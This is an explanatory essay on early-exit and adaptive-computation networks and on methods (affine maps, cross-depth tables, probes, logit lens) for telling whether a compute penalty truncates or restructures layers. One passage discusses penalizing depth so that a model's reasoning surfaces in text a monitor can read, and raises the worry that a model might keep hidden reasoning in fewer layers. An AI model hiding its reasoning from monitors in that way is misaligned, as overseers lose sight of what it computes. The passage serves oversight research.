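# Comparing early-exit and adaptive-computation networks with unpenalized baselines, layer by layer

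## What is a compute-penalized network, and what is it compared with?

An early-exit network can return its answer from an intermediate layer and skip the rest. An adaptive-computation network repeats a step of computation and learns when to stop for each input. A standard network, by contrast, passes every input through every layer, however easy the input is. Both alternatives are usually meant to save computation. *Shallow-Deep Networks* (Kaya, Hong and Dumitras, 2019) reported that image classifiers could produce the right label well before the last layer for up to about 95% of inputs, and called the surplus computation "overthinking".

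Ordinary training does not reward a network for finishing early. In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) followed one coding prompt through Llama 7B, a language model with 32 layers. A token (a word or piece of a word) needed 23.45 layers on average before the prediction settled, so a perfect stopping rule would have saved at most 26% of the computation. The word "for" at the start of a loop took all 32 layers, though it is among the easiest parts of code to predict. They therefore changed the training, as many others have in various ways.

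A network is *penalized* if its training includes any pressure to finish early. Its *baseline* has the same architecture and training data but learns only from its final output. The pressure can change when the network stops, and it may also change what the layers compute before that point. If layer 6 of the penalized network computes the same thing as layer 6 of the baseline, and the network just stops there, the penalty has caused *truncation*. If the layers before the exit hold different intermediate results, it has caused *restructuring*. Telling the two apart requires comparing the networks' intermediate results at *matched depth*, that is, after the same number of layers or repeated steps.

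### The state, the backbone and the exit heads

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, keeps a list of numbers for each token. This list is the state, and each layer adds a correction to it. In the notation of Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, layer l performs the update

h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

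where h_l is the state that enters the layer and F_l(h_l) is what the layer computes from it. Inside F_l, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then processes each token by itself. After the last layer the network normalizes the state and multiplies it by an output matrix W_U, which gives a score for every item in the vocabulary. Since each layer only adds, the final scores follow from the state at any layer plus everything the later layers contribute:

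scores = Norm[h_l + F_l(h_l) + F_(l+1)(h_(l+1)) + …] · W_U

This form keeps the state the same width at every layer, so the output matrix can be applied at layer 6 as well as at layer 32, although the scores at layer 6 may be meaningless. The network also still runs if a layer is removed, because the state passes to the next layer unchanged.

Some networks reuse one block of layers instead of stacking different ones. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the Ouro models on 7.7 trillion tokens. These models apply the same block up to four times, so their depth is measured by the number of loops.

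The main stack of layers is the *backbone*. An *exit head* is a small classifier, usually one or two layers deep, attached at an intermediate point of the backbone. Scardapane, Scarpiniti and colleagues (2020), in *Why should we add early exits to neural networks?*, write its prediction as y_i = c_i(h_i), where c_i is the head and h_i is the state it takes as input. The early layers of convolutional image networks have very large outputs, so Kaya and colleagues first pool each feature map down to 4×4 and then apply a single fully connected layer. They place these heads at six points, near 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the network's total computation. *LayerSkip* uses the model's own normalization and output matrix at every layer instead of separate heads.

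At run time, an early-exit network uses a rule to choose which exit to take. *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025) lists many such rules, including a threshold on the highest class probability and a requirement that several consecutive heads agree. Moving a threshold changes where the network stops without changing any weights. The exit depth of a trained network is therefore weak evidence of how training affected its layers, which is better judged from the training objective.

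Pressure to finish early enters training in four ways.

| Pressure | What training minimizes | Backbone weights it reaches | What it rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads on a frozen backbone | Losses at the exits, after ordinary training | None | Good readouts of fixed states |
| Exit losses | Weighted sum of the losses at all exits | For each exit, the layers below it | Answers that are readable early |
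| Layer dropping | Final loss of a randomly shortened network | The layers that remain for each sample | Tolerance of missing layers |
| Charge for steps | Task loss plus a term on halting time or exit depth | The layers or steps that feed the halting decision | Fewer steps at a tolerable loss |

### Heads on a frozen backbone

In *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?*, Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) use the term *disjoint* training for training the backbone and the heads in separate stages. The backbone first learns from the final loss alone, exactly as a baseline does. It is then frozen, and only the heads are trained to minimize Σ_k α_k L_k, where L_k is the loss at exit k and α_k is its coefficient. The gradient of each exit loss therefore stops at the head. Bajpai and Hanawal explain that without freezing, the layers would no longer serve only the final output, and final accuracy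 would generally fall.

The state at layer k is therefore the same vector as in the baseline, for every input and every k, so the network is a truncation of the baseline by construction. This also provides a check on any measuring method, because any measured difference between the two networks' backbone states must be measurement error.

An explicit preference for less computation does not change this, as long as the backbone stays frozen. In Ouro, for example, the exit gate is a small unit that reads the state after each loop and outputs a probability of stopping. In the second stage of gate training, Zhu and colleagues freeze the language model and measure I, the amount by which each extra loop lowers the prediction loss. The gate's target probability of continuing is σ(50 · (I − 0.005)), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. An extra loop that lowers the loss by less than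 0.005 therefore gives the gate a target that favors stopping. This penalizes computation, but it can change only the stopping point.

For language models, the guarantee is exact only when every token runs to full depth, because in the attention step a token reads vectors that the model stored for earlier tokens at the same depth (the key-value cache). Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, point out that a token that actually stops after loop 2 leaves no entries for loops 3 and 4, which a later token needs if it runs deeper. Ouro's code avoids this gap by running all four loops for every token, even those that exit early, so it saves no compute. Mishra and colleagues instead let the later token read the entry from the deepest loop that the earlier token reached. As a result, the later token's state at loop 4 can differ from the baseline's even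 though no weight has changed. A comparison of states should therefore run every token to full depth in both networks.

### Exit losses

*Joint* training minimizes the same weighted sum, Σ_k α_k L_k, over the heads and the backbone together. *Mixed* training, which Kubaty and colleagues propose, does this too but starts from a backbone that has already finished ordinary training. If exit k sits directly after layer k, the gradient for the weights θ_l of layer l is

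Σ_(k ≥ l) α_k · ∂L_k/∂θ_l

The baseline has only the last term of this sum. In a jointly trained network, the first layer receives gradient from every exit, a middle layer from the exits above it, and the last layer from the final output alone. As Bajpai and Hanawal explain, the early layers must therefore produce states that let the nearby head classify correctly and still hold what the final layer needs. Training can change the backbone to meet both requirements.

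The influence of early exits on training depends first on the weights given to their losses. Scardapane and colleagues report that the Inception image network used a weight of 0.3 for its auxiliary classifiers. Kaya and colleagues start every weight at 0.01 and raise it during training to the fraction of the network's total compute used up to that exit, from about 0.15 for the first exit to 0.9 for the sixth. Most methods in Bajpai and Hanawal's survey use the exit's index as its weight. *LayerSkip* uses weights that grow roughly with the square of depth. It supervises the exits in rotation because supervising every layer at every iteration slowed training and worsened the last layer's performance.

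The order of training can also change how much each exit influences what the network learns, even when the exit weights are the same. Kubaty and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each exit's gradient and the total gradient in a ResNet-50 (a 50-layer image network) on the Tiny ImageNet dataset. The middle exits aligned best with the total under joint training, while the deepest exits aligned best under mixed training, which is closer to how a baseline learns.

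An exit loss rewards a network for making its answer readable by the output head at early layers, but it does not penalize computation. During training the network runs all its layers, and the loss is the same whether or not any input ever exits early. The common weighting schemes even count late errors more heavily than early ones, which is a poor way to discourage depth. Without early-exit training, the head may be unable to read early states. When Mishra and colleagues stopped Nanbeige-4.2-3B, a two-loop language model without such training, after its first loop, its benchmark performance fell to zero. This shows that the output matrix could not use the first-loop state, but the state may still have held much of the answer in a form the matrix could not read. An exit loss might therefore change only the format.

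### Layer dropping

*Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth* (2016) introduced a different intervention, for a nearly opposite purpose. The aim was to train very deep image networks, some with more than 1,200 layers, by making them short during training and deep at test time. For each mini-batch, the method drops a random subset of layers and replaces them with the identity. In the general form that Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Drop Dropout*, give, the update becomes

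h_(l+1) = h_l + r · M · F_l(h_l)

where M is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. They set the scaling factor r to 1/(1 − p), which keeps the average update equal to F_l(h_l); some other implementations leave it at 1.

With layer dropping alone, the objective is the ordinary final loss, with no exit head or additional term. A dropped layer receives no gradient from that sample, and the remaining layers receive gradients computed without it. Over many samples, all the backbone weights can change. This training favors layers that still work when a neighboring layer is missing.

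Dropping layers at random is quite different from rewarding a network for finishing early. *LayerSkip* tries to bring the two closer by dropping late layers more often, with a rate that rises from zero at the first layer to a chosen maximum at the last, so that the model relies less on its later layers. But independent drops seldom produce an early exit. If each of the last four layers is dropped with probability 0.2, all four are missing together in only one sample out of 625. *LayerSkip* also adds exit losses, partly because an output matrix trained only on the last layer cannot be relied on to decode earlier ones. A change in its layers could therefore come from either the dropout or the exit losses.

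Layer dropping also complicates the choice of baseline. The natural baseline is the same model with a dropout rate of zero. *Don't Drop Dropout*, which covers more than 2,400 training runs, tunes the learning rate, batch size and weight decay for each dropout rate to keep the comparison fair. But dropping layers saves up to a quarter of the training computation, so a baseline trained for the same number of steps is a different network from one trained with the same amount of computation.

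### A charge for steps

Adaptive Computation Time, or ACT, is the classic case of an explicit price. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let a recurrent network apply its transition to the same input several times. After step n, a halting unit reads the state h_n and outputs a number between 0 and 1:

p_n = σ(W · h_n + b)

The steps continue until these numbers add up to at least 0.99. Suppose that happens at step N. The last step then receives the remainder R = 1 − (p_1 + … + p_(N−1)) in place of its own value, so that the N numbers sum to one, and the output is the average of the outputs at all steps with these numbers as weights. The *ponder cost* of the input is N + R, and training minimizes

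task loss + τ · (N + R)

with the ponder costs summed over a sequence. The constant τ sets the price of time.

N takes only whole-number values and has no useful gradient, so Graves treats it as fixed and differentiates only R. Raising any p_n before the last step lowers R by the same amount. The gradient for p_n is therefore the increase in task loss per unit of weight moved from step N to step n, minus τ. Training raises p_n as long as this increase is below τ, so τ sets how much error can rise in exchange for less computation time.

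The charge reaches the backbone by two routes. The halting unit reads h_n, so the gradient of the ponder cost runs through it into the transition weights. And once weight has moved to early steps, the task loss itself depends more on the early states. Neither route forces a new algorithm on the network. Raising the single number b brings the halts forward and leaves the transition untouched, and for an isolated input that is pure truncation. (In a sequence, ACT hands the average of the states on to the next input, so even a change in b alters later states.)

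Graves also reported a case where a time penalty distorted the states without reducing computation. Some networks were penalized for expected halting time instead of the ponder cost. They learned to keep the penalty low by putting nearly all the halting weight on step 1, just short of the threshold. They then kept computing until a later step N, where they made the state and output vectors so large that these dominated the average despite their small weight. Someone who compared the size of the states at matched depth would find a large difference and could easily mistake it for restructuring.

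In Graves's task of determining the parity of 64 numbers (whether the count of ones is odd), the network without ACT took one step and amounted to a feedforward network with a single hidden layer, so it has no second step to compare with the ACT network's second step. A baseline that runs a fixed number of steps and learns from the last would be more informative. Another option is to set the penalty weight τ to zero, as *PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) did in one arm of its ACT experiments. This isolates the effect of the penalty, but the baseline keeps the halting unit and its averaging.

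The same penalty works on ordinary layers. *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016) gives each residual unit of an image network a branch that outputs a halting score, and the ponder cost is the number of units evaluated plus the remainder. This version is more relevant to a layer-by-layer comparison because each residual unit has its own weights.

PonderNet replaces the price with a target. Its halting unit outputs q_n, the probability of halting at step n given that the network has not halted before, so the overall probability of halting at step n is p_n = q_n · (1 − q_1) · … · (1 − q_(n−1)). The objective is

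Σ_n p_n · L_n + β · KL(p ‖ G)

where L_n is the loss of the prediction at step n, G is a geometric distribution over halting times, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p departs from it. Banino and colleagues state that they do not explicitly minimize the number of steps. The divergence discourages pondering for much longer than G suggests, but it also resists halting much sooner, and with β at 0.01 it is a light hand. On parity, a G with a mean of ten steps produced a network that settled at about three. A mean of roughly one step was the only setting at which the network failed the task.

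The first term of this objective is a weighted sum of exit losses in which the halting unit supplies the weights. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) mainly argue that such a gate both picks the exit and sets how much training signal each loop receives, so it shapes the states it later chooses among. To separate these roles, they also train looped networks with fixed loss weights and no gate, which is equivalent to joint training with exit losses. Unlike the common exit-loss schemes, one of their weightings favors early loops, giving 0.3 of the total weight to the first of six loops and about 0.17 to the last.

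Ouro's first stage of training has the same form as the methods in this family, but it isn't meant to reduce computation. It trains the gate and the model together with the PonderNet objective, using a target distribution that is uniform over the four loops, with a mean of 2.5. Zhu and colleagues chose this target to keep any general preference for less computation out of the exit decisions. It is there to prevent the gate from putting all its probability on the last loop, which happened without it.

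Pavlova, Koroliuk and colleagues (2026), in *A Transformer Architecture Alteration to Incentivise Externalised Reasoning*, apply a price through reinforcement learning. They equip a pretrained language model with an exit head at every fifth layer and first train it to imitate its own full-depth predictions, with exits where an intermediate prediction already comes close to the final one. Then they reward it with

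R_task − λ · (average exit layer) − β · KL(policy ‖ base model)

Here λ sets how strongly depth is penalized, and the last term keeps the model's word predictions close to the original's without directly constraining the intermediate states. Training updates the exit heads and a set of LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to the frozen original weights. The adapters can change what the layers compute, within limits. In practice the penalty was mild, and the average share of layers used fell from 98% to about 95%.

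### Truncation or restructuring

Of the three kinds of pressure that can change the backbone, only the penalty on steps discourages computation, and PonderNet and the first stage of Ouro's training show that some versions of it barely do. Most of the evidence about what penalized layers contain comes from networks trained with exit losses or layer dropping, which limits what it can show about a compute penalty. If exit losses restructure a backbone, the cause is the requirement that early layers be readable, and a penalty on depth alone might act differently. Such a penalty could also reorganize a backbone that layer dropping leaves mostly unchanged.

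Graves raised the possibility of restructuring at the outset, speculating that on the parity task, higher values of τ lead the network to compute the parity of larger chunks of the input at each step and then combine the results. A network that handled small chunks and stopped sooner would leave part of the input unprocessed, and the parity of a part gives no information about the parity of the whole. Error rates and halting times alone are not enough to tell which of these two algorithms a network runs.

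Training a network to prefer less computation could truncate it or restructure it. If the network is only truncated, it stops earlier, and findings about the baseline's early layers still hold for it. A restructured network can learn a different algorithm. The difference matters to Pavlova and colleagues because they want a model to do less hidden computation, so that more of its reasoning appears in the text it writes, where a monitor can read it. If training only cuts layers off, a lower average exit layer means the model has given up the work those layers did. But if training can also rearrange the remaining layers, the model might do the same hidden reasoning in fewer of them.

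## What would each hypothesis predict at layer k?

In *earlier completion*, a network does the same reasoning as the baseline in fewer layers. This differs from truncation because the early layers do work that the baseline does later, and from learning a new algorithm because the reasoning is unchanged. Exit losses also make a fourth outcome likely, a *change of format*, in which layer k holds the same information as in the baseline but along different directions of the state, perhaps ones that the output matrix can decode. Telling the four outcomes apart requires a rule for when states in two networks count as the same.

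### Why equal computations can have unequal states

The obvious test is to subtract one state from the other, but this fails even for two networks that compute exactly the same thing. Take a feed-forward step F(h) = W_out · σ(W_in · h), where σ acts on each number separately. Pick any rotation Q, replace W_in with W_in · Qᵀ, and replace W_out with Q · W_out. Given the rotated state Qh, the new step returns

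Q · W_out · σ(W_in · Qᵀ · Q · h) = Q · F(h)

The input weights undo the rotation before σ acts, and the output weights restore it. Adding the result to the state gives Qh + Q · F(h) = Q(h + F(h)), so the next layer also receives a rotated version of its usual input. RMSNorm normalization allows this because a rotation leaves the length of the state unchanged (*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, 2026). LayerNorm subtracts the state's mean, which singles out one direction, so a network that uses it needs rewriting first. The outputs stay exactly the same only if the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix share one rotation (*ARO*, 2026).

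Networks trained from different random starts can differ partly by a rotation of their internal state. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) measured the loss barrier between independently trained networks, which is the largest rise in loss along a straight line between their weights. For two small GPT-2-style language models, the barrier was 4.35. It fell to 1.58 when they aligned the models with permutations alone, and to 0.41 when they also allowed rotations. For image transformers trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, it fell from 1.69 to 0.45 and then to zero with the same steps. The rotations they found by matching weights had angles spread almost evenly around the circle, so the rotations were largely arbitrary.

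The raw distance between two separately trained networks reflects their random initializations as well as any effect of the penalty. This distance is more informative when the penalized network starts from the trained baseline, as in mixed training, because both networks then begin with the same coordinates.

### Matching up to an affine map

Let P_k(x) be the penalized network's state after layer k for input x, and B_m(x) the baseline's state after layer m. The two states match if some invertible matrix A and offset c give

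B_m(x) ≈ A · P_k(x) + c

for inputs that played no part in fitting A and c. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) fits a map of this form, a matrix plus an offset, from one language model's states to another's. A convenient score for the fit is the share of variance it leaves unexplained:

E(k, m) = Σ ‖B_m(x) − A · P_k(x) − c‖² / Σ ‖B_m(x) − average B_m‖²

A score of 0 is a perfect match, and a score of 1 is no better than guessing the average state every time.

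The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports the usual argument for ignoring linear maps, which is that a linear layer placed directly after the state could undo any of them. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) also proves a theorem for the last layer. In the version given in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025), if two models assign identical probabilities to every output, and their states and output vectors span the whole space, then an invertible linear map relates their final states. The theorem needs exact equality, and the same paper proves that two models with almost identical output probabilities can have final states that no linear map relates. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) points out that the theory covers only the last state before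 the output probabilities. At layer 6 of 32, similar outputs do not guarantee an affine match, so finding one is real evidence.

A map more flexible than an affine one would be too permissive. Suppose the baseline's state holds two independent bits a and b, each coded as +1 or −1, and the penalized network's state holds their product, the parity. A nonlinear map could multiply a by b and match the parity perfectly, but the map would then be computing something the baseline has not computed. The best affine map from the two bits explains none of the parity's variance, because the product is uncorrelated with either bit alone. Under the affine rule, the parity therefore counts as present only in the penalized network, which has computed it.

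Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue for a stricter rule that ignores only differences in rotation and uniform scaling. Their reason is that gradient descent is sensitive to how strongly the state varies along each direction, and that independently trained networks tend to agree on the directions of largest variance. I think both rules are useful here. An affine fit tests whether two states hold the same information, while a rotation also tests whether they give it the same relative prominence. *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (2018) found that rotations aligned separately trained convolutional networks well at each layer.

 

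*Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* aligned networks' representations using only rotations. If aligning a penalized network with an unpenalized baseline takes more than a rotation, that suggests the penalty had an effect.

Affine maps can also overfit. Kornblith and colleagues prove that once the state is at least as wide as the number of inputs, any score unchanged by invertible linear maps is the same for all full-rank states. With a state of 4,096 numbers and 4,000 inputs, a map could fit two unrelated networks perfectly, which is why the definition requires new inputs. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports an extreme case in which linear maps between a Qwen and a Llama model at middle layers fit the training pairs to machine precision, yet the text decoded from the mapped states scored 0% on test questions. Some of that failure may come from the output matrix, which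 often cannot read middle layers, but none of it was visible in the training fit.

### One bit along two directions

A toy example shows how a change of format affects different readouts. Suppose each state has only two numbers, and the output matrix in both networks uses only the first, with a positive number meaning "yes" and a negative one "no". Each input has two independent bits, the answer z and some other fact u, both coded as +1 or −1. After layer 2, the penalized network holds (3z, u) and the baseline holds (u, 3z). The *logit lens* applies the network's own final normalization and output matrix to these states, so here it gives the sign of the first number.

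| z | u | Penalized state | Logit lens | Baseline state | Logit lens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | +1 | (3, 1) | right | (1, 3) | right |
| +1 | −1 | (3, −1) | right | (−1, 3) | wrong |
| −1 | +1 | (−3, 1) | right | (1, −3) | wrong |
| −1 | −1 | (−3, −1) | right | (−1, −3) | right |

The logit lens scores 100% on the penalized network and 50% on the baseline, which is chance. A *linear probe*, a classifier fitted to each network's states, scores 100% on both, because it can put its weight on whichever number carries z. Swapping the two numbers in one network's state gives the other network's state exactly, so E(2, 2) = 0.

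The baseline has therefore computed the answer by layer 2, but not in a form the output matrix can decode. A later layer has to add (3z − u, u − 3z) to convert it. Someone using only the logit lens would wrongly conclude that the penalized network solves the problem sooner. The probe shows that both networks have the answer by layer 2, but not that only the penalized network can exit there.

The swap is a kind of rotation (strictly, a reflection), but not a harmless one, because it changes where the bit lies relative to the directions that the rest of the network reads. If the whole baseline used swapped coordinates, its output matrix would read the second number, and the logit lens would score 100% there too.

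E can be low even when an intermediate result is missing from the penalized network. Suppose we change the example so that this network holds (3z, v), where v is a bit unrelated to u. The baseline's state has a total variance of 10, 9 from 3z and 1 from u. The best map still recovers z, so E is only 0.1, although u is gone. The same problem can arise in real networks because, as Belrose and colleagues note, their states often contain a few dimensions with very high variance. A low E is therefore weak evidence that a particular intermediate result is still present, and a probe for that result is a better test.

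A match also needs low error when the map is fitted in each direction, because the definition requires an invertible map. If the penalized state held z, u and an extra early guess, a map could recover the baseline's state from it perfectly, but not the reverse. Exit losses make this plausible, since early layers have to serve a nearby head as well as the layers above.

### The cross-depth table

A comparison at matched depth gives only E(k, k), which is high both for a network that runs ahead of the baseline and for one that does something else. The *cross-depth table* separates these cases by scoring every layer k of the penalized network against every layer m of the baseline. Its horizontal axis is k, its vertical axis is m, increasing upward, and e is the layer where the penalized network exits. The table below describes the four outcomes for a 12-layer baseline and an exit at layer 6.

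| Outcome | Definition, for layers k up to e | Best m for k = 2, 4, 6 | Pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truncation | P_k matches B_k, and one rotation shared with the output matrix works at every layer | 2, 4, 6 | Diagonal up to the exit |
| Change of format | P_k matches B_k, but the map has to differ between layers | 2, 4, 6 | The same diagonal |
| Earlier completion | P_k matches B_g(k), where g never decreases, runs ahead of k and skips none of the baseline's results | 4, 8, 12 | A steeper line |
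| Restructuring | At least one P_k matches no B_m | 2, none, none | No good match at any m |

Truncation and a change of format look the same in the table, so telling them apart requires the maps or the logit lens. The shared-rotation test suits transformers because their layers all write to one state. In a plain convolutional network, each layer can order its channels differently, so a map that varies with depth doesn't necessarily mean the computation differs. A network that reached the baseline's results in a different order would also count as restructured. A restructured network may still match the baseline's last layer at its exit, since both states support the same answers. The layers before the exit are therefore more informative.

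How low E must be to count as a match depends on how low it gets between two baselines that differ only in their random initialization. Kornblith and colleagues used such pairs to test similarity scores, checking whether each layer's most similar layer in the second network was the corresponding one. For ten-layer convolutional networks, linear regression identified the right layer 45.4% of the time, and variants of canonical correlation, which is unchanged by any invertible linear map, did so 1.4% to 15.1% of the time. Their own score, linear CKA, reached 99.3%. It compares how similar the inputs are to one another in each network, and is unchanged only by rotations and uniform scaling. In transformers, all the scores did reasonably well. For image networks, a table of affine fits that shows no clear layer matches may therefore reflect the score rather than the penalty, so a second table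 using CKA is a sensible check.

The closest precedent for the table is Csordás, Manning and Potts's *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025). They fitted a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B. Layers at the same relative depth predicted each other best, which they interpreted as the larger model "stretching out" the same kind of computation. Earlier completion would instead squeeze the baseline's computation into fewer layers. They also warn that the two models should be trained independently, without one learning from the other. A penalized network that starts from the baseline breaks this condition, so its diagonal may be partly inherited from the baseline.

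*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) found the same kind of diagonal across 24 language models with a different score. For a given text, the score compares two layers by the overlap between their lists of the ten most similar texts out of 2,048. For one news article, the lists from layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B had seven texts in common, while those from layers 10 and 30 of the same Llama model had none. The state therefore changes recognizably with depth, and if it didn't, the slope of a line in the table would mean little.

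In real tables, the line of matching layers is a wide band. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, trained a small network to reconstruct one language model's states from another's and to learn which layers to use. Across 42 pairs of models, the matching layers moved steadily deeper in both models, but the network used several neighboring layers to reconstruct each layer, and restricting it to a single one made the results worse. This is unsurprising when each layer only adds a correction to the state, but it means that a network running one layer ahead of its baseline will be hard to distinguish from a truncated one.

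There is a theoretical reason to expect a steeper line after joint training. Püttschneider, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits*, consider residual networks that minimize the final loss plus γ times the sum of the exit losses. They assume that some network exists whose loss at exit k is at most β · ρ^k, with ρ below 1. Those losses add up to a finite total at any depth, so a trained network within δ of the optimum has an objective of at most

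J = γβ/(1 − ρ) + β + δ

Every exit with a loss above ε adds at least γε to the objective, so at most J/(γε) exits can have a loss that high, regardless of the network's depth. Without exit losses, this limit doesn't apply, and a deeper network can spread its computation over more layers.

The bound can be very loose. If β is 2.3 (about the loss of a random guess among ten classes), each block can cut the loss by a fifth, γ is 1 and δ is 0, it allows 138 exits with a loss above 0.1, but the deepest network tested had only 54 blocks. The experiments are more persuasive, because networks with 18, 36 and 54 blocks all reached their plateau of nearly perfect training accuracy on CIFAR-10 within 30 blocks. But both the theorem and these curves concern losses at the exits, and earlier completion, a change of format or a new algorithm could each lower those losses.

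The line need not be straight, either. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) used a puzzle with known intermediate steps and found those steps concentrated in layers 26 to 30 of a 32-layer network trained only on its output. The steps were spread over many layers when training added losses at three intermediate layers and used a higher learning rate.

### Networks that match only in part

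A penalized network that exits at layer 8 might match the baseline up to layer 5 and then differ from it, so the outcome has to be stated layer by layer. Partial matches like this have been observed. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) compared 50-layer image networks trained with different final losses and found similar states through most of the network, with consistent differences only in the last third. Exit losses act directly on earlier layers, so they could make the differences start earlier.

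The interpretation of the departure depends on which later baseline layers, if any, layers 6 to 8 match. If they match none, the network is restructured from layer 6 on, and only findings about the baseline's first five layers carry over. If they match the baseline's layers 10 to 12, the network has reached the baseline's late results without producing those of layers 6 to 9. Whether anything is missing then depends on what those four layers do in the baseline, which a layer-by-layer comparison of the baseline with itself can show. Kornblith and colleagues found that in a convolutional network eight times deeper than the original, more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one. Skipping such layers loses little, so the result is close to earlier completion.

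The departure may also begin at a layer where the score is low enough to suggest a match. With a score of 0.05 at layer 5, the missing 5% of the variance could include the one bit that layer 6 depends on, as with u in the toy example.

A network that differs from its baseline only on difficult inputs is easier to miss, because E averages over inputs. Suppose a tenth of the inputs are difficult, and E is 0.02 on the easy ones and 0.6 on the difficult ones. If both groups vary equally, the overall score is about 0.08, which would count as a match at most layers. A depth penalty has the most computation to remove on difficult inputs, so they are a likely place for restructuring to appear.

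Scoring the groups separately fixes this, provided the groups are chosen by something other than the penalized network's own exits. Inputs exit late when the network's early states look uncertain, so grouping by exit layer builds a difference into the comparison. The number of steps in a problem is a better criterion where it is known. Csordás and colleagues found that ordinary language models used about the same depth on multi-step questions regardless of the number of steps, so it would stand out if a penalized network's match to the baseline changed with that number.

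Exits that vary by input also complicate the table. "Up to the exit" then means a different layer for each input, and column 6 should include only inputs that reach layer 6. This leaves fewer inputs in the later columns, most of them difficult, while the map still has as many parameters to fit. The method of Sudakov and colleagues partly avoids this problem, since it learns from all the inputs together but produces a separate layer correspondence for each prompt.

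## What do linear probes, the logit lens and the tuned lens each read?

A readout shows what one network's state at layer k contains by turning it into a prediction of something known, such as the correct label or the next word. An affine match between two states does not show what either contains. Linear probes, the logit lens and the tuned lens are readouts that leave the network unchanged and end in a softmax, which converts scores into probabilities. They differ in how many parameters they learn and in their prediction target. The table gives sizes for the largest GPT-2 language model, whose states hold 1,600 numbers and whose vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

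| Readout | Prediction at layer k | Target of the training | Trained numbers per layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe for ten labels | softmax(W · h_k + b) | True labels | 16,010 |
| Logit lens | softmax(Norm[h_k] · W_U) | No training | 0 |
| Tuned lens | softmax(Norm[A_k · h_k + b_k] · W_U) | The network's own output probabilities | 2,561,600 |
| Regression variant | softmax(Norm[A_k · h_k] · W_U) | The network's own final state | 2,560,000 |

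### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. At each layer of an image network, they fit the probe's weights W and bias b to minimize the cross-entropy between its prediction and the true label, without passing gradients back into the network. This fitting problem is convex, so it has no poor local minima, and a difference between two well-fitted probes reflects the layers' states and the data rather than the probes' initialization.

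A deeper layer cannot hold more information about the label than an earlier one, because it receives only the earlier layer's output. Probe error still falls with depth. In a ResNet-50 trained on the ImageNet photo collection, it fell from 94% after the first residual block to 31% after the last, with a single one-point rise in between. So a probe measures how easily a linear classifier can use the information. Alain and Bengio compare a photo of a lion with the same file printed as hexadecimal digits. The digits contain the same information, but a person could not quickly recognize the lion from them.

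Some of a linear probe's accuracy can come from the architecture rather than training. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, probe error fell from 8% to 2% within a network whose weights were still random, mostly because of the first nonlinearity. A probe accuracy of 98% at layer k may therefore not be a result of training. Probing an untrained copy of the network gives a useful minimum against which to compare both the penalized network and the baseline.

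A linear probe can predict labels that the network was not trained on. For example, Graves suspected that a time penalty leads a network to compute the parity of larger chunks at each step, and a separate probe for each chunk's parity could test this.

### What a probe can learn by itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a state that still holds the whole input. For example, a nonlinear probe could compute the parity of two stored bits, which a linear probe cannot do, although a linear probe can still memorize.

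To measure memorization, Hewitt and Liang use *control labels*. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 classes. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random class and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be an adverb throughout. No language model can have learned these assignments, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized them word by word. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on real labels minus the accuracy on control labels. They report these results for the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model:

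| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |

The hidden layer raised the probe's accuracy by only a tenth of a point but greatly increased memorization. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably help.

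Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers in opposite orders. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps the probe predict both real and random labels. The same effect could mislead a comparison between an early-exit network and its baseline at the same layer. If exit losses make the input's identity harder to read at layer 3, probe accuracy could fall there even though the network has computed just as much.

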